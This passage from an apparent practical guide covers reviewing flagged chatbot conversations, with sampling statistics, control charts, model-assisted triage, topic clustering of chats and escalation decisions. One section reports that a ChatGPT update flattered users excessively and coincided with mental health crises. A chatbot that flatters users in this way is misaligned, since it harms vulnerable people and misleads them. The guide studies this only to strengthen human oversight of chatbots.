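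A reviewer can't judge a flagged conversation completely blind, because she knows it was flagged. If it's in the urgent queue, she also knows that software rated it as serious. The team can still hide the score, the reason and the suggested verdict until she has decided. But when a user may have taken an overdose, the screen should highlight the relevant message immediately, because finding it a minute sooner matters more than getting an independent opinion.

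### Letting the model decide alone

A team with a second-stage filter already lets a model dismiss about 400 flags a day without a person reading them. The team could also let a model decide most of the remaining cases, leaving only the difficult ones to reviewers.

The DeepMind study provides good evidence for this. Across all 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the model decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the other 280, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the model's quotations. Jain and colleagues chose a confidence cutoff that performed well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. A model can also work at night, and if it decides a case alone, no stranger reads the user's private messages.

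Shi and colleagues tried the same approach on safety questions and found no gain on average. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and other settings, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below people or the model working alone, whichever did better. They had deliberately chosen tasks on which models often fail, and the models' confidence was only a moderate guide to when they were wrong. Chat review probably includes some cases that a model judges reliably, perhaps song lyrics, and others on which it is overconfident, perhaps veiled threats.

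Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had people choose in advance which cases to hand over to a model. They recruited 240 online workers to write lists of keywords for detecting toxic comments, and the model's verdict counted only for comments that contained one of their keywords. On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, the combination had higher precision than either the model or the keywords alone. On unfamiliar comments from Reddit, it beat the model alone but not the keywords alone. The researchers had also tried a version of their model in a Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

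The study didn't measure how many toxic comments fell outside the rules, which would be a serious omission in a search for suicidal users. But the method suits a small team, which can write the conditions in plain words. For example, the team might let the model dismiss a flag without a reviewer if the flagged words are song lyrics and nothing else in the conversation is worrying. The reasons reviewers give for dismissing flags show which conditions would save the most work.

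*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) makes the general case for automating easy decisions and saving people's effort for the hard ones. But software then decides which cases are easy. If a model confidently classifies a suicidal message as a joke, no person will see it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and a sense of a community's values, and that AI can only draw on the past. For example, users' emails alerted OpenAI to a kind of harm it was not yet looking for.

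Reviewers may also lose their skill if they rarely decide ordinary cases. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that hospitals require staff to practise important tasks regularly without AI. A chatbot team could review conversations without AI one morning a week, which would also give it independent decisions to compare with the model's.

### What to measure before handing over a type of harm

The team can start by recording the model's verdict on each flag without showing it to reviewers, who work as usual. This adds reading only when the verdicts differ, in which case another person settles the case without knowing which verdict came from the model. The team should count the results separately for each type of harm, because a model that judges fraud conversations well may do poorly on those about eating disorders.

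The trial's length depends on how many misses the team can accept. If a model misses nothing during a trial, its true rate of misses is probably below three per trial period (with 95% confidence, if misses occur independently). The team therefore needs three weeks without a miss to show that the model misses fewer than one fraud a week, and three years to show that it misses fewer than one planned attack a year. The model and the users will have changed by the end of those three years, so a small team can use its own data to justify handing petty fraud over to the model, but not planned attacks.

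It would be unfair to demand perfection from the model if reviewers miss cases too. Suppose that reviewers miss 30% of the 36 real problems in the daily queue and the model misses 10%. Reviewers alone would miss about 11 and the model alone about four. If their errors are independent and the team follows up every case that either marks as a problem, they would together miss only about one. So even if the model misses fewer problems, replacing reviewers with the model can mean missing about three a day that reviewers would have caught. To find problems that both missed, a second person has to reread a sample of the cases that neither marked.

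The team should also count how many harmless users the model would have acted against and consider whether it could undo those actions, since a mistaken warning is much easier to withdraw than a mistaken call to the police. The team can reasonably hand a type of harm over to the model when the model misses no more cases than reviewers do, its confident mistakes are rare in every language the users write, and someone can reverse its errors on appeal. The team needs to repeat the trial whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

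## Sampling the conversations that nobody flagged

In the example, 14 of the day's 50 real problems never reach the three reviewers, even with the second-stage filter. Four are among the 404 flags that the filter dropped, and ten are among the 49,460 conversations that the detector never flagged. A real team would have to estimate these numbers by reading conversations from outside the queue.

### Why the queue hides the misses

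Reviewing flagged conversations shows which flags were false alarms, but not which conversations the detector missed. If the detector stopped recognising talk of self-harm in Spanish, the queue would get shorter, and reviewers might take that as an improvement.

Facebook once reported what share of the hate speech it removed had been found by its software before any user complained. That share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The detector in the example would score 100% on this measure because it flagged all 36 problems that reviewers see.

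Retraining the detector only on reviewers' decisions about flagged conversations can make its blind spots permanent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines insurers that always investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. The model may then never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigates. A chatbot detector retrained this way has the same weakness, because nobody corrects its mistaken low scores.

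### Measuring a problem and discovering one

A team may read unflagged conversations to measure how many problems flagging misses, or to discover kinds of problem that nobody is looking for. For measurement, every conversation must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A team looking for new kinds of problem can read whatever looks strange, but the number of problems it finds that way is weak evidence of how common they are.

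The American tax authority, the IRS, keeps these aims apart. According to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, it audits about 15,000 randomly sampled tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Separately, it audits risky-looking returns to collect unpaid tax. It trains its risk model on the random audits, not the risky ones.

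Henderson and colleagues used past audit data to simulate combining random selection of tax returns with selection by predicted yield. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield brought in plenty of money but badly distorted the estimate of unpaid tax. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the distortion, though it did not guarantee an unbiased estimate. This is a good argument for adding a small random sample to a chatbot's review queue.

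Reading conversations at random intrudes on users who have given no cause for concern, much as critics say random audits burden honest taxpayers. Reviewers should therefore read sampled conversations with names masked. The team also has to remove "if our software flags a risk of harm" from the notice to users, which is false once reviewers also read unflagged conversations. "Our staff may read this conversation to check for risks" covers both flagged and unflagged conversations.

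### When the sample contains no problems

Suppose the team reads 60 conversations a day from outside the queue. If it takes them all from the dropped flags, it finds about 0.6 real problems a day (60 × 4/404). If it takes them all from conversations that were never flagged, it finds about 0.01 a day (60 × 10/49,460), or one every 82 working days.

After ten weeks, the team has read 3,000 unflagged conversations and probably found nothing. It would be a mistake to conclude that the detector misses almost nothing. If a share *p* of unflagged conversations contains a real problem, the chance that one reading finds nothing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* readings all find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible *p*, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would make such a run of bad luck only 5% likely:

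(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find no problems, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or about 49 missed problems a day.

In the example, the true number is ten a day, so the team has a 55% chance of finding nothing in 3,000 readings. The limit of 49 a day also assumes that reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they recognise only 70%, the limit rises to about 70 a day.

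Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They had in mind small medical trials in which no patient has had a side effect. For 3,000 readings, the exact limit and the rule of three are practically identical, but the formula also works for small samples and other confidence levels.

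The team can also use the formula to plan how many conversations to read. To show that the detector misses no more than ten problems a day, they would have to read about 15,000 unflagged conversations without finding a problem, which takes a year at 60 a day. If the detector does miss ten a day, there is a 95% chance that they will find at least one problem and the attempt will fail.

Reviewers at smaller services find more missed problems with the same amount of reading. The mental health charity with 1,000 conversations a day has four missed problems among its 974 unflagged conversations, so reviewers who read 60 of these a day would find one missed problem about every four days.

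Random sampling is also more likely to uncover a new problem if the problem is fairly common. If 1 in 500 conversations shows something nobody has thought of, a random sample of 1,500 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. At 60 a day, that takes five weeks. Reviewers need somewhere to record what they notice, because a new problem won't fit any category on the screen.

### Four ways to draw a sample

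In simple random sampling, every conversation has the same chance of selection. Software gives each one a random number and sorts the list by that number, and reviewers read the first 60. Because selection doesn't depend on the detector, this method can find problems the detector misses, but reviewers spend nearly all their time reading harmless chats.

*Stratified sampling* divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and samples each group at its own rate. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, illustrates how this can make an estimate more precise with a poll of 200 people. Support for a policy is 5% in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and 50% in the remaining tenth. A simple random sample estimates overall support with a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Keeping the total at 200 but taking exactly 20 people from the small group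 reduces the margin to 3.6 points, and taking 40 reduces it to 3.4.

A chatbot team can group conversations by the detector's scores. In the example, lowering the threshold to the lowest setting considered earlier would add about 750 flags a day, five of them real problems. These near misses make a useful group between the dropped flags and everything else.

| Group | Conversations per day | Real problems per day | Found by 60 readings | Best share of readings for measuring the total |
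|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped flags | 404 | 4 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Near misses | 750 | 5 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Everything else | 48,710 | 5 | 0.006 | 83% |

The last column uses a standard formula that makes each group's share of the readings proportional to *N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of conversations in the group and *p* is the share with a real problem. The formula also reproduces the sample sizes that Barnett calculates with YouTube's method. Dropped flags are the best place to look for problems, but a team that wants to measure the total number of problems would spend five-sixths of its time on conversations that almost never have one, because most of the uncertainty is there.

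Even with the best allocation, after a year of reading 60 conversations a day, the team would have only a rough estimate of 14 missed problems a day, give or take about 10. With a simple random sample, the margin would be about 13.

Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling rare but critical categories at a higher rate. In their example, 5% of conversations are mental health crises. A random sample of 60 would include about three of these, so a team might reserve 30 readings for them. The team first needs a rough way to recognise the category, such as a topic classifier or a broad keyword list. This method can make some mistakes as long as the team also samples the conversations it leaves out. They also suggest sampling transcripts of different lengths, since patterns may differ with length. They did not test either suggestion.

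Score-weighted sampling makes each conversation's chance of selection rise with its score, without sorting conversations into fixed groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Pinterest uses, which weights each post by its number of views multiplied by (score^γ + ε). The exponent γ, normally 1, sets how strongly the score counts, and the small constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. A chatbot team can leave the number of views out of the weight.

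To draw the sample, software picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each conversation, calculates −ln(*U*)/weight, and selects the 60 conversations with the lowest results. A spreadsheet can do this. If the sample is a small part of the whole, a conversation's chance of selection is about 60 times its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

At Pinterest, score weighting produced samples with 6 to 11 times the share of violations found when sampling by views alone. But in a simulation, raising γ, which sets the strength of the weighting, from 1 to 4 made the margin of error 2.9 times wider. Strong weighting makes low-scoring violations so unlikely to be selected that the few selected have a very large effect on the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a deteriorating detector, the estimates became less precise but stayed correct on average.

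Uncertainty sampling selects the conversations that the detector finds hardest to classify, such as those with scores closest to the threshold. Reviewing these helps improve the detector, but it can't measure the total number of harmful conversations, because conversations with very low scores are never selected.

Uncertainty sampling can also miss new problems. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, cite research in which uncertainty sampling handled changes near the decision boundary well, while random sampling was better at catching changes far from it. If users adopt a new slang word for suicide, their messages may score close to zero, so only a random sample is likely to include them.

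### Weighting the results

A team that samples groups at different rates has to correct for this when it estimates the total number of problems. It counts each problem it finds as one divided by the conversation's chance of selection. If the team reads one in 20 of a group's conversations, each problem it finds there counts as 20.

Suppose the team reads 60 conversations each working day: 30 dropped flags, 20 near misses and 10 from everything else. It draws them from all seven days of the week. The table shows plausible results after ten weeks.

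| Group | Conversations | Read | Chance of selection | Found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped flags | 28,280 | 1,500 | 1 in 18.9 | 15 | 283 |
| Near misses | 52,500 | 1,000 | 1 in 52.5 | 7 | 368 |
| Everything else | 3,409,700 | 500 | 1 in 6,819 | 0 | 0 |

The 651 problems in 70 days come to 9.3 a day. If the team forgot the weights, it would divide the 22 problems it found by the 3,000 conversations it read, get a rate of 0.73%, and conclude that it misses 366 problems a day, when the true figure is 14. The unweighted result is too high because the team deliberately read the conversations most likely to contain a problem.

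Leaving out the weights also distorts the mix of problems. The sample over-represents conversations that the detector scored relatively high but didn't flag, so if the detector is better at detecting fraud than eating disorders, fraud will look more common than it is.

The weighted estimate is too low because the team found nothing in the largest group, which contains five real problems a day. One find there would have counted as 6,819 and raised the estimate from 9 a day to 107. The team should therefore report each group separately. The filter probably drops between two and seven real problems a day, which is precise enough to be useful, but for the largest group the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 292 a day.

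### How platforms measure what they miss

Large platforms estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They sample views instead of posts because a post that nobody sees does little harm. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. A chatbot conversation usually has one reader, so a chatbot team can sample conversations directly. The team should sample users instead if a few people hold most of the conversations.

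YouTube calls its measure the violative view rate. According to Barnett, YouTube samples about 4,000 views a day from five groups, four based on a risk score and one for videos without a score. It adjusts the sample sizes daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett judged the method sound, but Google paid for his assessment and he had no access to the underlying data. Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate at 0.63% to 0.72% of views in late 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% in late 2024.

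These ranges reflect only the chance involved in sampling. YouTube says they don't account for reviewers' mistakes, which matter a great deal when violations are rare. If *p* is the true share of items that are violations, *r* is the share of violations that reviewers recognise and *f* is the share of harmless items they wrongly mark, the measured rate is *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*). Dobi and colleagues show that when both *p* and *f* are 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. If chat reviewers wrongly marked the same share of 3,000 unflagged conversations, they would report three false problems and at most one real one. A second person should therefore check every reported problem, which takes little time because there are so few.

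According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), at least two people judge every sampled item and a third settles disagreements. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on their share of views. In late 2021, for example, the limit for suicide and self-injury content on Facebook was 0.05%.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (2020), Torabi, Arora and colleagues report that Facebook's reviewers labelled about 1,000 items a day for each policy and could still go many days without finding one of the rarest violations. The researchers therefore grouped items by score, pooled up to 30 days of labels and calculated an upper limit on the violation rate. A team that reads 60 conversations a day should not expect to find rare violations more often.

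A measured rate can also change when users' behaviour doesn't. YouTube reports that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised its rate in early 2025. In late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in reviewer training and workflow. A chatbot team that rewrites its policy should have reviewers re-judge some old samples before comparing one month with the next.

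When the method stays the same, large samples can reveal small changes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that using language models to close gaps in enforcement reduced nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company measures wrongful removals by sampling content it has already acted on. A chatbot team can't use a similar sample of its bans to estimate what it misses.

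### Having a model read the sample

Pinterest makes up for the shortage of human reviewers by having a language model label the sample, while people check a random subset of its labels. In Dobi and colleagues' examples, the model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy. They report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review, with decisions of comparable quality.

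A small team could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it only has the budget to run its best model on a random 5,000 of the 49,460 unflagged conversations each day. That sample contains about one real problem. If the model detects 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it produces about six flags a day for people to check, and four or five of every 30 are real. Each confirmed problem represents about ten among all the unflagged conversations, before allowing for those the model misses.

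Having a model read the sampled chats finds far more than having people read 60 at random, and it keeps most of the chats private from staff. But like the filter, the model may share the detector's blind spots, and it looks only for what its instructions describe. So people still have to read a few conversations that no software has selected.

### Dividing 300 readings a day

The three reviewers have time for 300 readings on a working day. The filter's 952 flags a week take up about 190 of those each day, and hourly breaks take up the time for another 50, which leaves 60 for samples.

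| Use of time | Readings per working day | Real problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that passed the filter | 190 | 50 |
| Breaks | 50 | – |
| Dropped flags | 30 | 0.3 |
| Near misses | 20 | 0.13 |
| Random sample of everything else | 10 | 0.001 |

The samples find about two real problems a week. If the team lowered the threshold and spent the 60 readings on the extra flags, it would find almost eight. Sampling therefore makes sense only if the team uses the results to improve the screening. Suppose the dropped flags show that the filter mistakes a certain kind of message for a joke. If correcting its instructions stops it from dropping one real problem a day, the team catches seven more a week from then on.

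Sampling also leaves less time for each flag. Reviewers have just under five minutes per conversation with 60 samples a day, compared with a little over six without sampling. They also have to fit second opinions on uncertain cases into that time. In a busy week, the team can cut the samples of dropped flags and near misses, but it should keep the ten random readings, which are its only regular look at conversations that the detector rates as harmless.

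Randomly sampled conversations can also take longer to review than flagged ones because no highlighted message shows where to start. Reading a typical 30-message conversation in full takes about 12 minutes. A reviewer can halve this by reading only the user's messages and opening the chatbot's replies if something seems wrong. She may miss dangerous advice in the replies she skips, so a couple of the ten conversations are worth reading in full.

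A team without a second-stage filter should sample less. Reviewers who read 60 conversations a day from the unfiltered queue find more than four real problems, and it would be hard to justify missing those to read random samples instead. Switching only ten of those readings to random samples would miss less than one real problem a day, so the team can start with ten and add the rest once a filter has shortened the queue.

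The team should review the split every few months. If reviewers keep finding real problems in near misses, the team should lower the threshold so that these conversations are flagged and enter the queue. If reviewers find none in 1,000 near misses, the team can have them read conversations in languages or on topics it has hardly sampled instead.

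## Overview charts and grouped views

Reviewers work on one conversation at a time, so none of them may notice that a detector has stopped working in Spanish. A team therefore needs an overview page that combines its decisions, waiting times and sample results. The page should help the team notice a new problem, a broken detector or a growing backlog, and it should include only charts that could lead to action.

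### Beyond counting flags

Product dashboards often count flags. PolyAI, whose software answers phone calls for businesses, charts the number and percentage of calls that triggered its safety filters, and sorts the flagged content into hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A manager can see from these charts whether self-harm flags doubled in a week, but not whether the flags were correct, whether anyone has read them, or how many callers in trouble the filters missed.

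The measures in this table are more useful because each can lead to a decision.

| Measure | Example | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of each detector | 26% for the filtered queue as a whole | Fix or retire a detector whose flags are nearly all false |
| Age of the oldest unread urgent case | 60 hours on Monday morning | Read it now, and change the on-call rota |
| Estimated missed problems | Two to seven a day among dropped flags | Correct the filter or lower the threshold |
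| Share of machine verdicts overturned | 1% of dropped flags | Decide which cases the model may close alone |

The estimate of missed problems comes from the random samples, and precision from reviewers' logged decisions.

The oldest case matters more than the average wait. If reviewers read 50 urgent cases within 20 minutes each, but another has waited 60 hours, the average wait is only about an hour and a half.

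A low share of overturned verdicts can also be falsely reassuring. If reviewers reread all 404 flags the filter drops each day, they would overturn only four, or 1%. But those four are a tenth of the 40 real problems that reach the filter. The team should therefore count wrong dismissals separately from wrong alarms, and count only cases where reviewers decided without seeing the filter's verdict.

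### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose reviewers normally confirm 26% of the 680 flags that arrive from Monday to Friday, and last week they confirmed 23%. The team needs to know whether something has changed or whether this is chance. A control chart helps by plotting each week's figure between two limits that random variation seldom crosses. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of rules for reading such charts, explains that the limits usually lie three standard deviations from the centre line, hence the name "three-sigma limits". University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the formula for a proportion:

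*p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the usual share of confirmed flags, 0.26, and *n* is the number of flags, 680. The square root is 0.017, so the limits are about five percentage points from the centre, at 21% and 31%. A week at 19% is reason to search for a cause, unlike a week at 23%, which is within the limits.

The limits are wider when there are fewer flags. They are 15% and 37% for a single day's 136 flags, and 5% and 47% for a detector that raises 40 flags a week. The team should chart a detector like that by the month or quarter.

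A small but lasting change can take many weeks to show up as a point outside the limits. If true precision fell to 23%, any given week's figure would have only about a one-in-ten chance of being below 21%. *Sense and sensibility* also describes rules for detecting such changes from an unusually long run of points on one side of the centre line. The chance that any given eight weeks in a row all fall below the line is about 1 in 256 if nothing has changed, but about three in four after a fall to 23%.

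SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* points out that the formula assumes every flag has the same chance of being real. The formula also assumes that flags are independent of one another. A novelist who sets off 15 false flags in an evening breaks the second assumption, so it is safer to chart one case per user. If the 680 flags come from 450 users and precision is the same, the limits widen to 20% and 32%. The team should also calculate the centre line from a few normal months and then keep it fixed, since a line recalculated every week would fall along with a gradual decline in precision.

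Hospitals have more experience with such charts. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality* studied eight Australian public hospitals, five of which gave their boards a summary table in traffic-light colours. Many interviewees worried that unrealistic targets triggered red and orange warnings, and one described a board alarmed by a change that was "just common cause variation". *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* cites evidence that control charts help hospital decision-makers avoid such overreactions. It also cites a randomised trial in which using control charts was associated with fewer adverse surgical outcomes. There seems to be no comparable trial in chat review, but control charts cost almost nothing to try.

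The overview page should have few charts. About one point in 370 crosses three-sigma limits by chance, so six charts updated weekly produce a false alarm roughly once a year, while 60 produce one about every six weeks.

### Why the number of flags rises

Flags may rise because the chatbot has more users, the detector has changed, or more users are in trouble. The table shows how each could lengthen the filtered queue by 25%.

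| Situation | Conversations per day | Flags per day | Flags per 1,000 conversations | Real problems among flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 50,000 | 136 | 2.7 | 36 | 26% |
| A quarter more users | 62,500 | 170 | 2.7 | 45 | 26% |
| Detector raises more false flags | 50,000 | 170 | 3.4 | 36 | 21% |
| Almost twice as many real problems | 50,000 | 170 | 3.4 | 70 | 41% |

The last three rows look the same on a chart that only counts flags. The team can tell them apart by dividing flags by conversations and checking precision. Even with these checks, a detector that has become better at finding real problems would look like an increase in harm. To rule this out, the team can run the detector every week on the same set of old conversations, including some with real problems. If it flags more of them than before, the detector has changed, perhaps because its supplier updated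 the model.

Raw counts can mislead when reporting requirements change. Online platforms sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The work never stops* attributes the increase to a law that expanded reporting requirements, and describes the new figure as more realistic.

OpenAI's reports to the same organisation rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). That is a 79-fold increase, but the pieces of content in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the increase came from OpenAI including less content in each report.

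A fall in flags needs the same attention. If a tenth of the flags come from Spanish conversations and the Spanish detector breaks, the daily total drops from 136 to about 122, which is well within normal variation. On a separate chart for Spanish, the count drops from 14 to zero, which would happen by chance on fewer than one day in a million.

### Grouping conversations by topic

All these charts depend on categories chosen in advance. Reviewers can group similar conversations to look for problems that have no category yet. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose, which it now calls Anthropic Insights.

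Clio first extracts information from each conversation. A model answers a question such as "What task is the user asking for?" in a sentence or so, leaving out private details. Ordinary code can add facts such as the number of messages.

The next step is clustering, which sorts the conversations into groups. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers. A method called k-means then picks a set number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

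A model then gives each group a title and a short summary based on a sample of the answers. It also arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.

People inspect the groups on a map or in a tree, and can colour them by growth, language or the share of conversations that a detector flagged. For research on general use, analysts see only the descriptions, and Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations. For safety work, Anthropic removes these minimums and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts.

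Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $49. At that price, a full week of conversations would cost the team in the example about $170.

Clio works best when many conversations share a pattern. It uncovered a network of accounts all asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic banned the accounts for coordinated abuse.

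Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's detectors. A model scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each group's average score with the share the detectors had flagged. The detectors often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of "unconstrained" role-play. The researchers took the model's scores as correct, so the comparison can only suggest which groups to read. A small team could start by grouping its dismissed flags to see which false alarms are worth fixing.

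### How far to trust the groups

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations about 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, and its accuracy was above 92% in each of the 15 languages. On a second set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material, and partly to overlap between the topics.

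People also checked Clio's work on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests.

These results apply only to what a conversation is about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original study did not validate questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour. A team therefore can't rely on the 94% figure when it groups conversations by how distressed the user seems.

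Group titles can also be exaggerated, according to the appendix. Clio's instructions slightly favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour, so Clio may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". A model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one every time, so a team should always allow the answer "nothing notable".

Group size is also a poor measure of how common a problem is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups and one topic may be split among several. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to count problems and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

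A question's wording also affects the categories it produces. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research teams wrote their own questions and tested them on public chats. Some of the questions then produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Such errors are hard to catch because the researchers cannot read the conversations. A small team that is allowed to read its own conversations can open a few from each group before acting on the group's title.

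### Rare cases inside ordinary groups

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Suppose the conversation with the fired man who asked about the car park ends up in a group of 100 about losing a job. If the model reads ten of them to write the group's title, there is a 90% chance that it won't read his. Even if it does, the title will describe what most of the others have in common.

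A conversation can also end up in the wrong group because each one goes into only one group. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a user asks for a soup recipe and then mentions an overdose, the conversation may appear under cooking.

*ProbeLLM* (2026), which groups the mistakes of AI models, uses a clustering method that marks outliers as noise instead of forcing them into a group. In chat review, these outliers would make a useful extra group to sample, though most would probably be odd but harmless.

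*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) presents a system that can cluster the individual steps of AI agents without having a language model process each one, which keeps costs low. New steps can be assigned to existing groups, but Dar warns that old groups "can force a stale lens on new data". A chatbot team that keeps last year's groups may similarly file a new kind of delusion under philosophy. The team should rebuild the groups every month or so and compare them with the old ones.

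Stronger privacy protection makes rare cases even harder to find. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Any result can be at most e^ε times as likely with a particular conversation in the data as without it, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The system also skips groups below a minimum size. This is a good design for publishing statistics, but it cannot alert anyone to one person in danger, because a single conversation has almost no influence on the results.

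Summarising each user's activity suits that task better. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise each interaction, then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically list them. The final summary cites individual interactions, so a reviewer can check the originals. A small team would probably benefit more from these summaries than from a map of topics, unless its main problem is coordinated spam.

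### Harms that nobody chose to count

In 2025, OpenAI's monitoring missed a harm that had no category. According to a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, the company closely tracked how many people used ChatGPT and how often they came back. But neither these figures nor its investigators' searches for problems such as fraud covered users who were losing touch with reality.

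In April, OpenAI tested several versions of an update. Users preferred one of them and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version flattered people too much, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the usage figures. It released the update on a Friday and, after users complained, had decided by Sunday to withdraw it. The version it restored was also too flattering. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died.

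Grouping conversations by topic might have revealed the pattern sooner, but only if somebody had recognised it as a problem. In 2024, Clio grouped some Claude conversations under the title "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states". Tamkin and colleagues listed the group as an interesting use of the chatbot, alongside role-playing games. The conversations may well have been harmless, but the title alone could not show whether some of those users were becoming delusional.

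*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied eight weeks of failures in one AI agent system and found a similar limit. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, though they stopped 87% from recurring. The most effective way to detect failures was to have a person read the output.

A small team can reserve part of its overview page for concerns that fit no category. These might include user complaints, random samples, and conversations that reviewers marked as worrying for some other reason. There will be too few cases to set control limits, so one person should read the whole list every week. If three similar cases appear in a month, the team can search past conversations for more and decide whether to build a detector.

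## When a reviewer's decision leads to action outside the chat

Recognising a dangerous conversation may help nobody if the team takes the wrong action, or none. Most possible actions involve only the operator and the user. A few also involve a parent, a friend or the police, and these are the hardest to reverse.

### The possible outcomes and who decides

The table lists a suggested decision-maker for each outcome in a team of three led by the founder. The harder an action is to undo, the more people should have to agree to it, or the more senior the decision-maker should be. But if someone may get hurt within hours, the reviewer on duty should be able to take any of these steps alone.

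| Outcome | Who might decide | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the flag | One reviewer | Yes, if a new flag reopens the case |
| Warn the user or pause the account | One reviewer | Mostly |
| Ban the account | Two people | Yes, on appeal |
| Change the model | Whoever maintains the chatbot, after a test on old conversations | Yes, but it affects every user in the meantime |
| Notify a parent or trusted contact | Two people | No |
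| Call the police | The founder or a named deputy | No |

Changing the model is easy to forget because it does nothing about the user whose conversation was flagged. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports one such change, which OpenAI announced in October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. This limit doesn't require anyone to judge a particular user's intentions, but it also applies to historians and novelists.

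A ban stops the user from planning anything on that account, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the team can no longer see what he is doing and he may open another account the same evening.

Notifying relatives is a newer option between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI notifies parents with linked accounts about a teenager's acute distress and, since July 2026, also when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. It is working on alerts for paused accounts. Parents cannot read the conversations, and OpenAI says it gives them only the information they need to support the teenager's safety. A parent can do things that neither a chatbot company nor a police officer can, such as stay with the child overnight or remove a gun from the house.
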